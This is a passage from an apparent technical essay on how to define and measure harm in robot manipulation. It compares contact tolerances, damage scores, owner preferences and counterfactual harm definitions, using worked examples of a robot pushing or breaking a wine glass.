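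Even people who judge contact by how much the object can tolerate disagree about pushing a wine glass. IMPACT gives a wine glass a high rating, so its planner would try to avoid the glass. A force threshold of 2 N would allow the push, because sliding the glass takes only 0.44 N. SafeVLA-Bench and SafeManip can also give different verdicts on the push, as they do on a forearm resting on a glass.

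The first three positions would each need an extra rule to classify the gripper's contact with the bread as harmful. Balaji and colleagues mention contamination as one kind of harm from liquids, but DamageSim counts particles of liquid on an object, so it would miss a thin smear on the gripper. People would object to the bread if they knew what the gripper had touched, but they might not be able to tell that from watching the robot hand it over.

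Asking people has other problems. A scratch on a workbench may not bother its owner, while the same scratch on a rented kitchen cabinet could cost a tenant money. Two people who share a kitchen may disagree about the same cabinet. A robot also can't ask about each contact while it is moving, but it can ask beforehand which objects matter and how much wear is acceptable, then turn the answers into tags and limits. Used this way, the fourth position supplies numbers for the second and third. OopsieVerse allows this because its users decide how damage affects the reward or ends a run.

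A workable cost probably has to combine the positions. Contact tolerances can be used to identify risky contact before anything breaks, and a damage score can account for harm the ratings missed. Judging hygiene requires a record of earlier contacts, and the owner has to decide whether scuffs matter. Combining the positions still doesn't determine whether moving the glass 3 mm is harmful, because each one compares the result with something different.

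### Worse than what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. In a simple form, the harm of action $a$ is

$$h(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;U(\bar a)-U(a)\big)\big].$$

$U$ is the value of the outcome to the person affected, and $\bar a$ is the default action. The average accounts for uncertainty about what would have happened under the default. If the person is at least as well off as they would have been under the default, the harm is zero.

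The result depends on the default. Suppose a jar is worth 10 points to someone who wants it. Moving their glass subtracts 0.1 points per millimetre, breaking it subtracts 6, and each second of delay subtracts 0.1. A robot that delivers the jar without delay scores 9.7 if it moves the glass 3 mm and 4 if it breaks the glass.

| Default action | Value | Harm from the 3 mm push | Harm from breaking the glass |
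|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go around, 5 seconds slower | 9.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Reach the jar with no touch or delay | 10 | 0.3 | 6 |

If the default is to stay still, breaking the glass counts as harmless, because the jar is worth more than the glass. Most owners would object. One solution is to leave out the jar and value only the glass. Compared with staying still, the push then does 0.3 points of harm and the breakage does 6. A constrained policy separates reward from cost in the same way, which prevents a valuable delivery from offsetting a broken glass.

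The last row has a different problem. It may penalize the robot for contact that no existing robot could avoid. The middle row is fairer if the slower route exists, but someone has to find that route.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of value instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. If the owner's default is 9, the 3 mm push is harmless because its outcome is worth 9.7. Breaking the glass is harmful because its outcome is worth 4 and the slower route would have avoided the breakage. With a default of 9.8, the push is also harmful, but only if the robot could have reached the jar without contact or delay.

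The two definitions can also disagree about whether the robot is responsible. Suppose a cat is about to knock the glass off the table, and the robot breaks it first. The simple formula counts no harm relative to staying still, because the glass would have broken anyway. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation under which the robot still counts as the cause. A cost that deducts points when the robot breaks the glass gives the same answer and needs no information about the cat.

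The costs in robot benchmarks contain baselines, although their designers rarely describe them that way. A displacement limit compares each object with its starting position. A health score compares it with an undamaged object. The lowest unsafe-success rate compares each policy with the best one tested, so the standard changes whenever someone tests a better policy.

A simulator makes some of these comparisons easy. An engineer can replay a scene with the robot standing still and subtract any movement that still happens, such as objects settling onto a table. Finding the best alternative is harder because it requires searching for a safer way to do the same task. For the drawer task, replaying careful human demonstrations would be a practical start.
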